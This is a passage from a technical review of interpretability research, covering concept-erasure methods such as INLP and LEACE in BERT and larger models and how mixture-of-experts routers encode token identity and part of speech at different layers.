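Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for single words, some associated with men and some with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100 percent accuracy before the procedure and 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 percent. INLP therefore erases a property only for linear probes. A transformer's layers are not linear, so they may still be able to use it.

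Newer erasure methods also work against some nonlinear probes. After erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three other kinds of probe predicted the gender of a short biography's subject only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than a constant guess. On another dataset, one kind still beat the constant guess by about 7 points.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final hidden states, just before BERT's word-prediction layer, and used two controls:

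- **Random directions.** Deleting hundreds of directions does damage whatever they encode, so they also deleted equally many random ones.
- **Restored tags.** They attached the correct tags to the edited states and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing tags can account for the damage.

With the word visible in the input, BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly. Erasing 12 coarse POS tags reduced this to 61.9 percent, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 89.7 percent. Restoring the tags raised accuracy to 97.3 percent. Erasing phrase boundaries didn't reduce BERT's accuracy, although a probe could detect them with about 84 percent accuracy.

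Erasing part-of-speech tags reduced BERT's accuracy at guessing a hidden word much more for some categories than for others. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. Knowing that the missing word is a determiner nearly identifies it, because there are so few determiners. For categories this small, erasing the tag is hard to distinguish from erasing much of the word's identity.

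More generally, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may put weight on features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. INLP then damages the correlated features too, so performance can fall even if the model never used the property. Restoring the tags only partly guards against this, since the retrained layer may use them to make up for other losses, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

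### Erasure in a single step

INLP deletes far more than necessary. In the example with two noisy numbers, a second round would delete the only remaining direction and leave nothing. The average noun is at (1, 1) and the average verb at (−1, −1), so deleting only the direction between them would make the averages equal while preserving the difference between the two numbers.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than ignore its input if and only if all tags have the same average hidden state. A linear probe's average score for nouns is its score for the average hidden state of nouns, so if the tags' averages are equal, the probe's scores can't differ between tags on average. Variation around the average can't reduce the expected cross-entropy either, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores.

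Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance. If $\mu$ is the average of all hidden states, the edit is

$$h' = h - S^{+} Q\, S\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $S$ rescales the space so the hidden states vary equally in every direction, $Q$ keeps only the directions that covary with the tags, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 18 tags, this erasure removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and afterwards a linear probe could still predict the tags better than a constant guess.

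In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the amnesic experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection is a simpler method that deletes one direction per tag, which runs from the average vector of all other tokens to the average vector of tokens with that tag. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any edit.

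| Tags erased | Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | After equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 coarse | INLP, original study | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| 12 coarse | INLP, repetition | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| 12 coarse | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| 12 coarse | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 45 fine | INLP, original study | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| 45 fine | INLP, repetition | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
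| 45 fine | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| 45 fine | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

Erasing the coarse tags lowered BERT's performance by 32 points in the original study but by only 4 with LEACE, so most of the original drop probably came from erasing other information along with the tags. Erasing the fine tags with LEACE still lowered performance by 23 points, which supports the conclusion that BERT uses those tags.

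In the repetition with INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the fine-tag directions, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that they did not reproduce the original finding. The control may be flawed, because random directions remove more dimensions than the same number of INLP directions. INLP's directions overlap, so in a parallel experiment with hidden words, removing 900 of them lowered the number of independent dimensions by only 440. Random directions hardly overlap, so removing 765 of them leaves about three of BERT's 768 dimensions.

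With LEACE and mean projection, the control may be too mild instead. Erasing random directions changed the hidden states less than erasing the same number of directions that separate tags, because the tag-separating directions carry more of the variation.

### Where erasing the tag matters most

Elazar and colleagues also erased the coarse tags from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers run. With the word visible, word accuracy fell most at layer 11, by 41 points more than when they erased random directions. Belrose and colleagues repeated this with LEACE and also found the largest drop at layer 11, with only mild effects before layer 8. They note that linear probes, by contrast, predict tags best from earlier layers.

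Later layers can rebuild tag information that an early edit removes, so this result doesn't show that early layers' tag information is unimportant. When Elazar and colleagues erased the tags in one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in a later layer, the shortfall was 17 to 46 points. The edited states probably still contained enough information to identify most words, and a later layer could compute the usual tag from the word. Fewer layers remain to do this after a later edit, and only one remains after layer 11.

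A model can rebuild an erased property very quickly. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a new linear probe explained none of the variation in a physical property after a LEACE edit. After the next attention component, a probe explained 90.9 percent of it, compared with 91.2 percent in the unedited model.

The pattern changed when BERT received a placeholder instead of the word. Erasing the tags then had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could predict the missing word's tag accurately only towards the end of the model. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers scored only 33 to 42 percent, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the same tag, because those layers had no word from which to rebuild the tag. Whether early or late layers seem to matter more can therefore depend on whether the model receives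 the word.

The layers at which erasing a property affects the model can also depend on which token the researcher edits. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, had BERT choose between singular and plural verbs, such as *goes* and *go* after *the boy that holds the keys*. Erasing number from the subject noun harmed the choice only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the verb's position harmed the choice only after layer 9. Linear probes could recover the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but by the last few layers BERT had already copied it to the verb's position.

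How well erasure works also varies with depth. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes to check whether edits to BERT changed the target property and left another property intact. Linear edits were more reliable in later layers, and nonlinear edits in early and middle layers. A linear method may therefore understate the importance of early layers because it works less well there.

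Erasing part-of-speech tags from every layer prevents later layers from rebuilding them, at least in linear form. Belrose and colleagues did this in LLaMA and Pythia models, fitting each edit after applying all the earlier ones. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, and Pythia 12B's rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Random edits had almost no effect. They conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But predicting from token frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia text. Pythia 12B did worse than this, so it must have lost more than grammatical categories.

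### Readable layers and fragile layers

Jiang applied INLP to larger models as well, after fine-tuning them on the synthetic tasks. The relative loss is the share of a model's margin over guessing that the edit destroys:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Deleting up to 256 directions removed 0.71 of Pythia-160M's margin on Parity and 0.89 of Mamba-130M's. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed 0.024 and 0.013. In the small Parity models, deleting only the first probe's direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9 percent, according to the main text. An appendix gives losses of 19 and 32 percent for what seem to be two of the same models and doesn't explain the difference. The loss reported in the main text was small because deleting one direction was an incomplete edit.

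The larger edits were often incomplete too, and new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on these larger models. On Parity, where guessing scores 0.50, new probes still averaged 0.54 on Pythia and 0.64 on Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds, but collateral damage could make them too large. On Dyck, erasing 256 random directions removed 0.42 of Pythia's margin, since they make up a third of its 768 dimensions. Results also varied widely between random seeds. In one small Mamba trained on Parity, INLP reduced a new probe to chance after removing 23 directions, and the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear encoding that no linear probe could detect.

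Jiang then compared the layer where a probe is most accurate with the layer where deleting its direction does the most harm. On Dyck, they were different layers in all three pretrained models:

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative loss there | Most fragile layer | Relative loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 12 | 0.19 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.21 |
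| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 24 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.46 |

The probe on Mamba's last layer was 99 percent accurate, but deleting the probe's direction hardly affected the model. This contrast did not appear on Parity, where both peaks in Pythia-160M were at layer 12 and no layer of Mamba was clearly fragile. The comparison also deletes only one direction per layer, so it measures how much a model depends on that direction, not whether it needs the property. Repeating it with full erasure at each layer would require a method that reduces a retrained probe to chance accuracy in models of this width.

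These are small models on artificial tasks, so the results for bracket depth may not hold for linguistic properties such as part of speech. The warning about single directions applies more broadly, because checking an edit requires training only one new probe.

### Checking before comparing early and late layers

A researcher who erases POS tags from an early layer and then from a late one should train new probes before comparing the drops in performance. If a new probe can still predict the tags at the edited layer, the drop doesn't measure the effect of losing them. If it can't, but a probe two layers later can, the model has reconstructed the tags, which may explain a small drop. The comparison is fair only if the two edits erase the tags about equally completely and do similar damage to other information.

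Input ablation already includes part of this check, since Antoine and colleagues trained a new classifier for every shortened path, but erasure could add evidence about what information the routers use. A researcher could apply LEACE to the input of each late router in dbrx-base and test whether the expert choices still predict tags. Training a new linear probe on the edited inputs would not be enough, because choosing the highest-scoring experts is nonlinear. Two tags can have the same average score for an expert even if tokens with one tag always score near the average and tokens with the other score far above or below it. The expert choices could then still reveal the tag, so the researcher would have to probe them as well.

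## What routers respond to at each depth

Researchers can also study routers without training a classifier. They run a model on the same token in different contexts and compare which experts the router picks for that token at each layer. These comparisons are relevant to the main doubt about Antoine and colleagues' routing experiment, which is whether early expert choices reflect a token's part of speech or only its identity, from which a classifier can guess the usual tag.

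### Averages over contexts

*OpenMoE* (2024), which introduced a family of open MoE models, reports "context-independent specialization", meaning that a token tends to go to the same expert whatever its context. Routers learned these assignments early in training and largely kept them. *OLMoE* (2024) also reports that experts specialise by vocabulary in its model, which is one of the six that Antoine and colleagues later used. If routing depended only on the token at every layer, a classifier using the path could do no better than predict the token's usual tag.

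However, averaging a word's routing over many contexts can make context seem less important than it is. Suppose *walk* is a noun in 80 percent of its occurrences, and a router sends every noun use to expert 3 and every verb use to expert 5. The router separates the two uses perfectly, but anyone who only counts where *walk* goes will find 80 percent of its occurrences at expert 3 and may conclude that context hardly matters.

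In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection. They point out that *OpenMoE* pooled each token's occurrences without checking whether the token kept the same experts across contexts, and reported results for only one layer.

### The same token, layer by layer

Hayashi and colleagues made that check in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. They had the model write 851 C programs from one prompt and compared matching positions in pairs of programs. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of experts at two positions, their Jaccard similarity is

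$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of eight that share six experts have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6. Random choices would give about 0.016. For programs that compiled to different machine instructions, the averages were these (with the first layer numbered 1):

| Layer | Same token at both positions | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.513 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
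| 27 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 39 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

At layer 1, two occurrences of the same token had between six and seven of their eight experts in common. At layer 39, they had between four and five in common. The overlap between different tokens was highest around layer 15, which suggests that routers there respond partly to something the two contexts share.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates in the first layers and context in the middle ones. The first half of that is well supported. The second half goes too far, because even at layer 15 the same token had more than twice the similarity of different tokens. The contexts were also unusually alike, since every program answered the same request to sort a list of numbers, and a semicolon in C does much the same job everywhere. More varied text might lower the same-token figures considerably. In 20 pairs of programs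 that were identical up to some point and then diverged, the similarity for matching tokens, averaged over layers, fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 about 200 tokens later. (Some of that fall may come from a change in which tokens happened to match.)

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found the same trend in ordinary language. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the token *apple* went to mostly the same experts in an everyday context as in a programming context, and the overlap shrank in later layers. Their evidence is a figure without numbers, which covers this word and a six-token sentence placed in an everyday context and a medical one. They think *OpenMoE* found context-independent routing because its models had too little training, but they did not test this explanation.

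They also explain why routing should start out this way. For two tokens with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the scores that the router's matrix $W_r$ produces can differ by at most

$$\|W_r x_1 - W_r x_2\| \le \|W_r\|\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

where $\|W_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. (Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version.) In the first layers, two occurrences of *apple* still have similar hidden states, because little has been added to the embedding they share. Their scores must then be similar too, and they will usually get the same experts. The reverse doesn't hold. Two inputs can differ greatly in directions that $W_r$ ignores and still receive the same scores, so an unchanged expert choice is not evidence of an unchanged hidden state.

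### Words with more than one sense

A larger experiment varied the meaning of a word instead of its surroundings in general. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They ran them through DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral-8x7B and Mixtral-8x22B, counted the experts that the two occurrences had in common at each layer, and corrected for chance:

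$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Two random sets of $k$ experts out of $N$ would share $k^2/N$ experts on average, which is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 (8 of 256) and 0.5 for Mixtral.

In all three models, two uses of a word shared fewer experts when their senses differed than when they matched, and this difference grew in the intermediate layers. Averaged over layers, the difference had *t* statistics of 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B. If half the pairs had matching senses, these correspond to about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.49 standard deviations, which are too large to dismiss. Mixtral-8x7B is one of Antoine and colleagues' six models, so the routers in at least one of those models respond to more than the token.

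The set-up probably exaggerates the effect. Olson and colleagues asked the model to define the word in its context and wrote the start of its answer, a sentence about working out the word's meaning. This prompt may make the model represent the sense more clearly than it would with ordinary text. The experiment also doesn't test parts of speech, since two senses of a word can both be nouns, as with the *bank* of a river and the *bank* that lends money.

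Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tested that pair in a small model of their own, with four experts per selection. The two uses of *bank* shared one expert out of four in two successive routing steps (a Jaccard similarity of 14.3 percent) and two in a third (33.3 percent). Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this as routing through 86 percent different experts. The result comes from a single pair of phrases, and they don't specify the layer.

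### Three uses of the colon

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* is the study closest to a test of grammatical role. It plots the highest-scoring expert at each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 colons, which mark a type in Python code, introduce a list, or separate hours from minutes. The three uses form visibly different bundles of paths, even though the token is the same.

A path therefore carries information that the token alone doesn't. But the plot doesn't include a measurement of where the bundles diverge, so it doesn't show whether early or late routers separate them. The three uses also come from different kinds of text. A colon between two numbers in a server log differs from one in a library notice in its neighbouring tokens and subject matter as well as its role, and a router could respond to any of these.

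The same study offers better evidence about depth. It splits each router's input into a part that affects the expert scores and a remainder that the matrix $W_r$ turns into zero:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r\, x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

In six models, probes found token identity mostly in $x_{\text{blind}}$, which can't influence the choice of experts at that layer. The difference in size alone could explain much of this. In gpt-oss-20b, a router scores 32 experts, so $x_{\text{vis}}$ has at most 32 dimensions out of 2,880. Token identity was nearly absent from $x_{\text{vis}}$ in the middle layers and stronger in the first and last ones. Size can't explain this change with depth, because the number of dimensions is the same at every layer.

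This helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Nuriyev and Kulp could often identify the exact token from its complete path through gpt-oss-20b, which includes both ends of the model. In the middle layers, tokens that followed the same path often had similar meanings instead. For example, one group over layers 8 to 16 contained *overseas* and two Chinese words with the same meaning. These middle paths could still help a classifier predict tags, because words with similar meanings often share a part of speech.

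In three of Antoine and colleagues' models, late expert choices predicted tags less well than early ones. This is surprising if token identity returns in the last layers, because late choices should then predict tags fairly well. Either token identity returns to less than its starting level in those models, or early routers have some other advantage.

### What experts receive at each depth

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They then measured how much the mix of clusters each expert received differed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. This routing specialization rose in two phases, one early in the network and a stronger one in the middle layers.

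They also applied the measure to the tokens that each expert's output makes more likely as the next word. This output specialization increased sharply in the late layers, especially with the finest clusters. Finer clusters tend to give higher scores anyway, because merging clusters can only reduce the measured difference. The experts they labelled with a language model's help loosely fit this pattern. One near the start of OLMoE responds to chemical and biological suffixes, while one in the last layer makes closing brackets in LaTeX more likely.

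The rise in the middle layers is evidence against locating this information simply in the early layers. But the clusters group vocabulary items regardless of how they are used, so every *walk* falls into the same cluster whether it is a noun or a verb. The score can therefore show that a router sorts words into classes, but not that it distinguishes two uses of one word.

The same limitation applies to Ternovtsii and Bilak's main results. Their model has eight layers of 1,024 experts and 76 to 84 million parameters. Its routers choose experts by the angle between a token's vector and each expert's learned vector, which makes the choices easy to inspect. Early layers were the most selective. The highest-scoring expert received an average probability of 0.29 at the first layer and 0.09 at the last, and the first layer also used its experts more unevenly.

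Selectivity doesn't show what a router selects for, so the paper compares two ways of grouping tokens. One separates function words (such as *the* and *or*) from content words, and the other separates frequent from rare content words. The function-content split matched the routing better at all eight layers, by a margin that tended to grow with depth. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes early layers as separating words by frequency. At the first layer, 77 experts specialised strongly in function words, which made up over 98 percent of the tokens received by the most specialised expert.

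These first-layer experts are the best evidence in this literature for early grammatical sorting. They would also make early paths good predictors of tags such as determiner and conjunction, which Antoine and colleagues' classifier recognised most reliably with Phi-3.5-MoE. But a router can send *the* to a function-word expert by recognising the word itself, without identifying its grammatical category. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) describes a four-layer model with similar routers. Three language models classified 44 to 54 percent of its experts as syntactic, but they used lists of each expert's most characteristic tokens, so these classifications were also based only on words.

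Two further studies found the clearest grammatical patterns in deeper layers. *Self-Routing* (2026) uses part of the hidden state as the expert scores, without a learned matrix. Over about 4.5 million token positions, the tokens that each expert received most often were a noisier mix in early layers and formed stable groups of punctuation and function words from the middle layers onwards.

Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained an eight-layer English–German model with routers in every second layer. They measured the mutual information between expert choice and three categories: irregular word forms, regular inflections and auxiliaries, and words that organise clauses. From the first router to the last, it was 0.052, 0.038, 0.115 and 0.021. When they mixed the two languages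 from the start of training, the values were 0.195, 0.067, 0.260 and 0.074. The third router had the highest value both times, but with the languages mixed from the start, the first router's value was 75% as high. They acknowledge that they did not fully separate these categories from token identity.

### Why late choices might predict tags badly

Late routers may sort tokens by something other than grammar even if their input contains grammatical information. In *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025), which covers DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and other large models, neighbouring tokens tended to go to the same expert at layers 17 and 43 but not at layers 1 and 3. Neighbouring words usually have different part-of-speech tags, as in *the old bridge collapsed*, so a router that often sends a whole phrase to one expert is a poor guide to each word's part of speech. Some neighbouring tokens are pieces of one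 word and share a tag, which weakens the argument slightly.

Subject matter can't always be what neighbours have in common, because Wang and colleagues found that texts from unrelated fields could use nearly identical sets of experts in deep layers while the model was processing a prompt. The next word may be what they share, given the late rise in output specialization that Herbst and colleagues measured. One could check by training a classifier on late expert choices to predict the next word's tag. If it predicted that tag better than the current word's, the late part of the path would be informative about grammar after all, but about the next word's grammar.

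### The same word with different tags

The direct observations agree most about the first layer, where the choice of expert depends heavily on the token. They also show that context affects routing more as depth increases, at least up to the middle of the model. Together they support the explanation that early paths predict tags well because they identify words. None of these layer-by-layer results comes from dbrx-base, deepseek-moe or Phi-3.5-MoE, so they don't establish that explanation for those models.

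To separate the two explanations, a researcher would hold the word fixed and vary its tag. Houghton and colleagues' 78 noun-verb forms, such as *walk*, would be a ready-made list. For each layer $\ell$, one could compare the average similarity of expert sets between occurrences with the same tag and occurrences with different tags:

$$G_\ell = \bar{J}_\ell(\text{same word, same tag}) - \bar{J}_\ell(\text{same word, different tags})$$

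Suppose a model uses eight experts per token. If two noun uses of *walk* share seven experts at layer 1, and a noun and a verb use also share seven, both similarities are 7/9 and $G_1$ is zero. If the same pairs share six and four experts at layer 15, the similarities are 0.60 and 0.33, so $G_{15}$ is 0.27. That pattern would mean that the early router's choice of experts depends on the word, while the later router's choice also depends on whether the word is a noun or a verb. If $G_\ell$ were instead large in the first few layers and shrank with depth, that would support the view that grammatical information itself is located early.

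The comparison needs a control for neighbouring words. Attention runs before the router even in layer 1, so the router may send *walk* to different experts in *the walk* and *to walk* because of the preceding word. If the experts differ just as much between *the walk* and *a long walk*, where *walk* is a noun both times, the router is responding to the preceding word rather than the part-of-speech tag. Comparing different words, such as *walk* and *talk*, would also help. If a router separates nouns from verbs in general, two nouns should share more experts than a noun and a verb.

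No study found so far reports this test, although it requires no training and only modest computation. The colon experiment already suits it, because it uses one token in several roles and records the token's expert at all 48 layers. Calculating the overlap within and between the three groups at each layer would show where the router begins sending them to different experts, though for punctuation rather than for nouns and verbs.

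## Why results from different architectures are hard to compare

Two models can process grammar in similar ways and still give different ablation curves, because they may differ in the signal available to the probe, their number of layers, what they learned to predict, and which vectors the software returns as "layer 4". Results from other models may therefore not apply to dbrx-base, deepseek-moe or Phi-3.5-MoE, and none of the layer-by-layer observations of routers came from these three.

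### A running sum and a list of choices

Li and Subramani trained probes on both the hidden states and the attention outputs of the same models. In the middle layers, probes recovered a word's base form with roughly 0.6 to 0.9 accuracy from hidden states, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs. A layer's attention output contains only what attention adds to the residual stream at that layer, while the hidden state also carries what earlier layers added. Removing the early layers from a probe's input could therefore lower its accuracy much more when the probe uses attention outputs.

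Like attention outputs, a routing path can lose information when a layer is removed, even if later hidden states still hold it. Suppose attention in layer 1 of a four-layer mixture-of-experts model computes each token's grammatical category and writes it into the residual stream, where it stays. The first router sorts tokens by category, and the other three sort them by subject matter. Without layer 1, a probe on hidden states can still read the category from layers 2 to 4, but a probe on the routing path loses nearly all information about it because the remaining routers sort by subject matter.

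In a mixture-of-experts model, late routing choices may repeat some of the information in early ones. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) recorded each token's top expert at every layer and counted how many tokens followed each path. Tokens concentrated in a small fraction of the possible paths, even in a model whose routers worked independently. The concentration was stronger in a design that constrains the paths, so removing the early choices from a probe's input might lower the probe's accuracy less in that design, regardless of which layers process grammar.

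### Four layers out of 16 and four out of 40

In the experiment by Antoine and colleagues, removing four layers takes away a quarter of OLMoE's path but only a tenth of dbrx's. The amount that each layer's choices can convey also varies. If a router picks $k$ of $N$ experts, the choice carries at most $\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$ bits, ignoring order:

| Model | Layers with a router | Experts per token, of total | Share removed with four layers | Maximum bits per layer | Maximum bits in full path | Accuracy, full path |
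|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbrx-base | 40 | 4 of 16 | 10% | 10.8 | 433 | 0.86 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 6.9 | 221 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 2 of 8 | 12.5% | 4.8 | 154 | 0.84 |
| deepseek-moe-16b | 27 | 6 of 64 | 15% | 26.2 | 706 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 4 of 60 | 17% | 18.9 | 453 | 0.82 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 8 of 64 | 25% | 32.0 | 513 | 0.75 |

Four layers of OLMoE can convey up to 128 bits, while four layers of dbrx can convey only up to 43. The same point on the horizontal axis therefore represents very different amounts of lost information, so the slopes of different models' curves are not comparable.

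Deepseek-moe has 28 layers, but the first uses an ordinary feed-forward network, so the model's full path has 27 × 6 = 162 numbers and starts at layer 2. This matters because deepseek-moe is one of the three models whose early choices predicted tags better than late ones. In other models, the choice of expert depends on the token most heavily at layer 1, where deepseek-moe makes no choice.

Shared experts, which process every token, are another difference. Antoine and colleagues mention them only for deepseek-moe, but Qwen1.5-MoE has them too. If shared experts do the processing that all tokens need, the routers may divide tokens differently than they would without shared experts. But this can't explain which models showed the early advantage, because deepseek-moe showed it and Qwen1.5-MoE is not listed among the models that did.

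### Whether the numbering of experts lowers the scores

The three models with 60 or 64 experts per layer had the lowest accuracies, although their paths can convey the most information. This may be because the classifier apparently received expert numbers as quantities rather than as labels.

Suppose a router sends most determiners to experts 1, 30 and 52. If each expert has its own yes-or-no input, the classifier needs only a positive weight for each of those three. If the input is a single number from 1 to 64, the classifier's score for "determiner" has to be high at 1, fall, rise at 30, fall again and rise at 52. A ReLU unit can add only one bend to that curve. To give each of $N$ experts an arbitrary score $c_e$, the classifier can use $N-1$ units:

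$$c_e = c_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} w_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(e - j)$$

That takes 7 units for a layer with 8 experts and 63 for a layer with 64. Using only the top expert at each layer, the classifier would need 224 units for Mixtral and 1,008 for OLMoE, but it had 100 in total. Although it doesn't need an exact score for every expert, it has to approximate much more in the models with many experts.

The results for deepseek-moe fit this explanation. Adding the other five experts at each layer to the top one left accuracy at 0.80, as if the classifier could not use them. The order of the list may also make classification harder, because an expert that ranks first for one token and fifth for another appears in different columns. But order can't explain the whole difference, since the three models also had the lowest scores when the classifier received only the top expert.

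The explanation remains unproven because the same three models also have the fewest layers and use the fewest parameters per token, between 1 and 2.8 billion compared with 6.6 to 36 billion for the others. Their routers may simply separate grammatical categories less well. Mixtral also fits the explanation poorly, since it has the fewest experts to encode but scores below both models with 16.

Antoine and colleagues do not report a comparison with yes-or-no inputs, which would be the obvious test. Renumbering the experts at random would not be enough, because one arbitrary numbering is likely to be about as hard to use as another. The test would also matter for comparing early and late layers, because some of the early advantage could come from the coding. If early routers send each category to a few experts and late routers spread it over many, quantity coding makes the late choices harder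 to use.

### Layer number or share of the depth

Layer 8 is halfway through OLMoE but only a fifth of the way through dbrx. Researchers often divide the layer number by the total number of layers to compare models of different depths, which assumes that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If both models computed a token's category in their first four layers, unscaled layer numbers would give a better comparison. Removing the first quarter of each model's layers from the probe's input would then remove exactly those four layers for OLMoE, but those four and the next six for dbrx.

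Jiang's experiments show how much the choice of scale can matter. After training on bracket depth, the layer where deleting the probe's direction did most harm was layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 10 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By number, the two are close. As shares of the distance from the first layer to the last, they are 64 and 39 percent. (The losses varied so much between training runs that neither peak is very certain.)

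Some differences between architectures hold whether depth is measured by layer number or as a percentage of the model's layers. When Jiang probed for the number of open brackets in real Python code, accuracy came within a point of each model's best at about layer 7 of 12 in Pythia-160M (55 percent of its depth) and about layer 20 of 24 in Mamba-130M (83 percent).

However many layers a model has, the first receives the bare embedding and the last prepares the model's output. When comparing models, it may therefore make sense to count early layers from the start and late layers from the end.

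### Predicting the next word or restoring a hidden one

Many of the results on hidden states come from BERT, which learned to restore masked words from the text on both sides. The six routing models learned to predict the next word. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, isolated the effect of the training objective. They trained a six-layer transformer from the same starting weights and on the same English sentences with three objectives: predicting the next word, restoring masked words, and encoding a sentence for translation.

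One study measured how much a hidden state reveals about its own token. At each layer, it collected 5 million hidden states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token. The mutual information fell from layer to layer in the next-word model and, less steeply, in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

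Clustering measures how the hidden states are arranged, not all the information they contain, so Voita and colleagues checked the result in another way. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as *is* with *are*, *was* and *were*, and counted how many of a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The three curves had much the same shapes as before. The findings also held for a second dataset, other amounts of training text and other starting weights.

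A model's training objective affects what its late layers encode. At the word *book*, the final layers of a next-word model must predict what follows, so the exact identity of *book* matters only as far as it helps that prediction. A masked model must predict the word itself, so a probe may predict tags well from its late layers just because those layers identify the word again. Removing the first or last layers from a probe's input could therefore give opposite results for two transformers with the same design but different objectives.

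Grammatical information also changed with depth. Voita and colleagues looked at supertags, detailed categories that specify what a word combines with on its left and right. In the next-word model, the part about the left context became more important and then less so, while the part about the right context developed. A late layer in such a model may encode less about the current word's grammar because it encodes more about what comes next.

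Still, the training objective alone doesn't predict how results change across layers. Li and Subramani found that base-form accuracy fell most steeply in BERT and DeBERTa, the models that read in both directions, and they report no recovery in the last layers. Part of the reason may be that DeBERTa V3 was trained to detect replaced words instead of restoring hidden ones. The measures also differ, since one is a linear probe's accuracy on thousands of base forms and the other is a count of clusters for 1,000 tokens.

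Antoine and colleagues cite earlier work on mixture-of-experts models with both an encoder and a decoder. In those models, experts specialised in syntactic features only in the encoder, which reads the whole input, and not in the decoder, which writes from left to right. All six of Antoine and colleagues' own models work from left to right, yet their routers separate parts of speech to some degree, so the earlier result doesn't carry over directly either.

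### What further training changes

Further training can change which layers encode a property, even when the architecture stays the same. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained linear probes for part-of-speech tags on each layer.

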